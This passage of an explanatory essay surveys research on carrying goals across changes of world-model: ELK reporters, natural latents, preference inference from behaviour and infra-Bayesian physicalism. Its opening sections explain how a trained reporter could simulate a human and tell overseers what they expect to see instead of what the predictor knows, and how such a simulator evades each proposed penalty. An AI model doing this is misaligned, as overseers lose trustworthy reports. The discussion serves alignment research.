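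Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a limit on computation. The translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what happened to the diamond, whereas the simulator has to infer this again from the video. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking through them may take longer than simulating a person, at least when the training cases are easy to reason about. They leave open whether someone could choose training cases hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

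They also consider a test much like our earlier comparison of a map with and without the clock. The simulator works equally well with any predictor that produces the same video, while the translator gives nonsense if someone rearranges the predictor's variables. So we might penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by first checking that it has the expected predictor and answering at random if it doesn't. It then works with only one predictor, but still bases its answers only on the video. The check adds little length if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

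Making the answers depend on the predictor's state isn't enough either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when that state changes. A simulator can use the state as a random seed to choose among situations consistent with the video. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but carry no information about what the predictor has inferred.

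Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one coherent way it could fail. They show that training could produce a human simulator under each of these limits, but not how often this would happen.

### Diamonds in a new physics

These arguments also point to the opposite danger, that a limit on complexity may exclude the correct bridge. A jeweller knows diamond as a hard, clear crystal, and a chemist can describe it fairly briefly as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a regular lattice. But if the new model describes only quantum fields, the bridge has to specify which patterns in the fields count as a nucleus with six protons and which count as a bond, how many flaws the lattice may have, and how many atoms it takes to make a diamond. Each specification makes the bridge longer, and applying it to the fields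 in a room takes a great deal of computing.

Suppose the correct bridge is 50,000 bits long and a human simulator is 20,000. Any length limit that allows the correct bridge also allows the simulator, and if we prefer shorter bridges, we will wrongly choose the simulator. Using Levin's score doesn't change this choice, because the simulator would have to run about 2^30,000 times as long as the correct bridge to lose its advantage.

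Computers seldom raise this difficulty because engineers design their circuits so that a few voltage thresholds are enough to read them. The states of a future physics, or the inner workings of a large neural network, may not be so easy to read. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that differ from ours in a messy way, with concepts that are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones.

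There may also be several correct bridges. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* mentions that we could define diamond by its physical and chemical properties or by its molecular structure. The two definitions might agree in our universe but not in another. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as just a matter of definition. If so, we can't settle it by restricting which bridges are allowed, and the person whose values we are carrying over may never have considered the question.

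### When a translation is sure to exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which some translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Matching predictions don't ensure that one agent's latent is a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

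They divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assume that each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between them, so that once we know the latent, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Under this assumption, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent can also be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature is the standard example. Two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and we can determine it from either one. Once we know it, the details of one portion don't help us predict the details of the other.

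The proof starts from the fact that Alice's latent equals both some function f₁(X₁) and some function f₂(X₂). Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since these two are always equal, each is independent of itself and therefore can't vary. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either one accounts for the dependence between them. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to get it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. There is also a proof for a version with small errors, which matters because exact cases are rare.

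This helps de Blanc's agent with the thermostat, since temperature should survive in any new model that makes the same predictions about the gas. Other goals are less secure. Wentworth and Lorell say that latents of this kind don't always exist. The guarantee fails for an undetectable theft, because nothing in the video determines whether the diamond is gone. It also requires the old and new models to make the same predictions. The four-cell and five-cell corridors don't, and a new model usually replaces an old one because it predicts better.

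The theorem also proves only that a function exists, and sets no limit on its length or running time. If Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of the temperature, the theorem still holds, but Alice has no feasible way to find the function without the key.

The models that people and machines learn may be more alike than these cases suggest. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes methods that learn a shared space for the internal states of different models without altering the models. AI agents can use such a space to exchange information. This makes short bridges between networks more plausible, although a map that is good enough for sharing information can still mistranslate a goal in rare situations that matter.

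### Values that nobody has written down

De Blanc assumes that programmers have written down the old utility function. We have to infer a person's values, however, usually from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a triviality result for this inference in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

We can describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy π states what the person does in every situation, and the planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows π perfectly still has to find a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π. Every reward function fits if the planner ignores it and always outputs π, so the person's behaviour is compatible with any values.

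The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

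Each of these pairs needs only a few more bits than π itself. No pair can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward function gives π. The pair we would recognise as correct is probably longer, since it has to separate what a person wants from a large number of particular biases. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods. The correct pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct pair is longer but don't claim to prove it.

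Their other result concerns the correct pair and its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

> (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who wants to be healthy and plans fairly well therefore behaves exactly like one who wants to be ill and plans perversely. In any reasonable programming language, the two descriptions differ in length only by the few bits needed to write two minus signs. Counting running time as well as length makes no difference, because negating twice takes almost no time. An appendix shows that the absurd pairs of goals and planning methods also remain among the simplest under Levin's measure.

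The mirror-symmetric corridor had the same kind of tie, and a shared command broke it. Here, observing more behaviour can't help, because π already includes everything the person would do in any situation. A mistake could also have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy an assistant might follow, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

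They conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as sensible planning. People presumably share such assumptions already, since they often agree about what others want.

Looking at how a person's brain reaches a decision may supply some of the missing information. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she is attracted to him, wants him to win and trusts his confidence. For this hand, the two reward functions are opposites. If her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants his money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants him to win.

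Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we know that the variables in her brain mean what we take them to mean. We need an interpretation map to determine which of two programs her brain runs, and our view of her values will depend on that map.

### Values that refer to programs

Kosoy and Appel propose to define an agent's values in terms of programs, so that no bridge between physical models is needed. They first consider requiring every model of physics to come with a map to a fixed set of states the agent cares about. They reject this because a hostile agent in another universe could encode a picture of our world, described in terms of those states, into the microscopic details of its own universe, so that a very short map would recover it. If our agent prefers simple hypotheses, it would then have reason to think it lives in that universe, and the hostile agent could influence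 its decisions.

In their theory, a *computational universe* is a list of the outputs of every program in some finite set. The agent doesn't know which list is correct, because it can't run all the programs. A hypothesis specifies which combinations of a computational universe y and a physical state x are possible and sets upper and lower limits on their probabilities. The "infra" in the theory's name refers to using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan.

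An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. It adds a set α of computational universes that the physical state doesn't distinguish from the true one, y. Roughly, α must contain y, and replacing y with any other member of α must give a combination that the hypothesis still allows. The universe runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output.

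Suppose there is only one program, which prints 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. Under one possible hypothesis, a lamp is green if the program prints 1 and red if it prints 0. When the lamp is green, we can't replace the 1 with a 0, because the hypothesis rules out that combination. So α contains only the universe in which the program prints 1, and the program is running. If the lamp's colour doesn't depend on the program, α may contain both universes, and we can't conclude that the program is running.

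An intermediate case is a lamp that is green with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1 and with probability 0.3 if it prints 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on green and 0.1 on red, for a total of 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program then has at most a 0.4 probability of not running.

Chalmers's conditionals concern what would happen if the physical system were in a different state. The bridge transform instead depends on what the physical world would be like if a program had a different output, which is also what Kosoy asked about the encrypted upload. Putnam's rock does badly on this test because its temperature would be the same whatever the automaton's next state was.

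An agent's loss function, the negative of a utility function, then depends only on y and α. Neither refers to a particular model of physics, so the agent can replace its physics without changing what its values refer to. If an agent wants diamonds, we choose a theory in which diamond is easy to define and consider the programs that simulate this theory. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the programs that compute it. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to handle theories that involve chance.

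This elegantly avoids writing a bridge by hand, but some of the difficulty probably remains. The agent needs a hypothesis in which the behaviour of quantum fields depends on the output of a chemistry program, and finding one may be as hard as finding a bridge from fields to crystals. If the old theory is false, as the four-cell corridor was, it's also unclear whether anything in the universe runs its programs.

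Whether a program is running also seems to depend on what the agent knows. If the agent is already certain of a program's output, as with a program that computes 2 + 2, every computational universe it considers gives that output, so the program always counts as running. If the agent used ordinary probabilities instead of sets of distributions, nearly every program would count as running, and unlimited pancomputationalism would return. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and suggest that, because the agent is part of the universe, its memory physically records a program's output once the agent has learned it, and other agents can agree that it does. They present this as a question for further research.

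Most of the dispute concerns the monotonicity principle, which says that running more programs can never make things worse. The principle follows from two features of the theory. First, the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because some finer detail of the world might depend on that program. Second, the agent always prepares for the worst case. When few programs seem to be running, the agent must therefore allow for others that might be, including the ones it would most dislike. As a result, a world with few programs can never score better than the same world with more.

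Suppose an agent cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green one. Then the worst outcome for it must be having neither experience, and the best must be having both, even if it would find the green room unbearable. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is always the worst outcome. For any agent of this kind, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and creating another, disconnected world is never a mistake.

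Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the theory may need to change, or that we should accept the consequence. In a review a year later, Kosoy still considered it the strongest objection, and every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something strange. They expect that an AI with the monotonic version of a person's values would usually act well, and would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, though they say this needs more careful analysis. But if someone does hold that certain lives are worse than no life, no loss function that obeys the principle can carry that value over.
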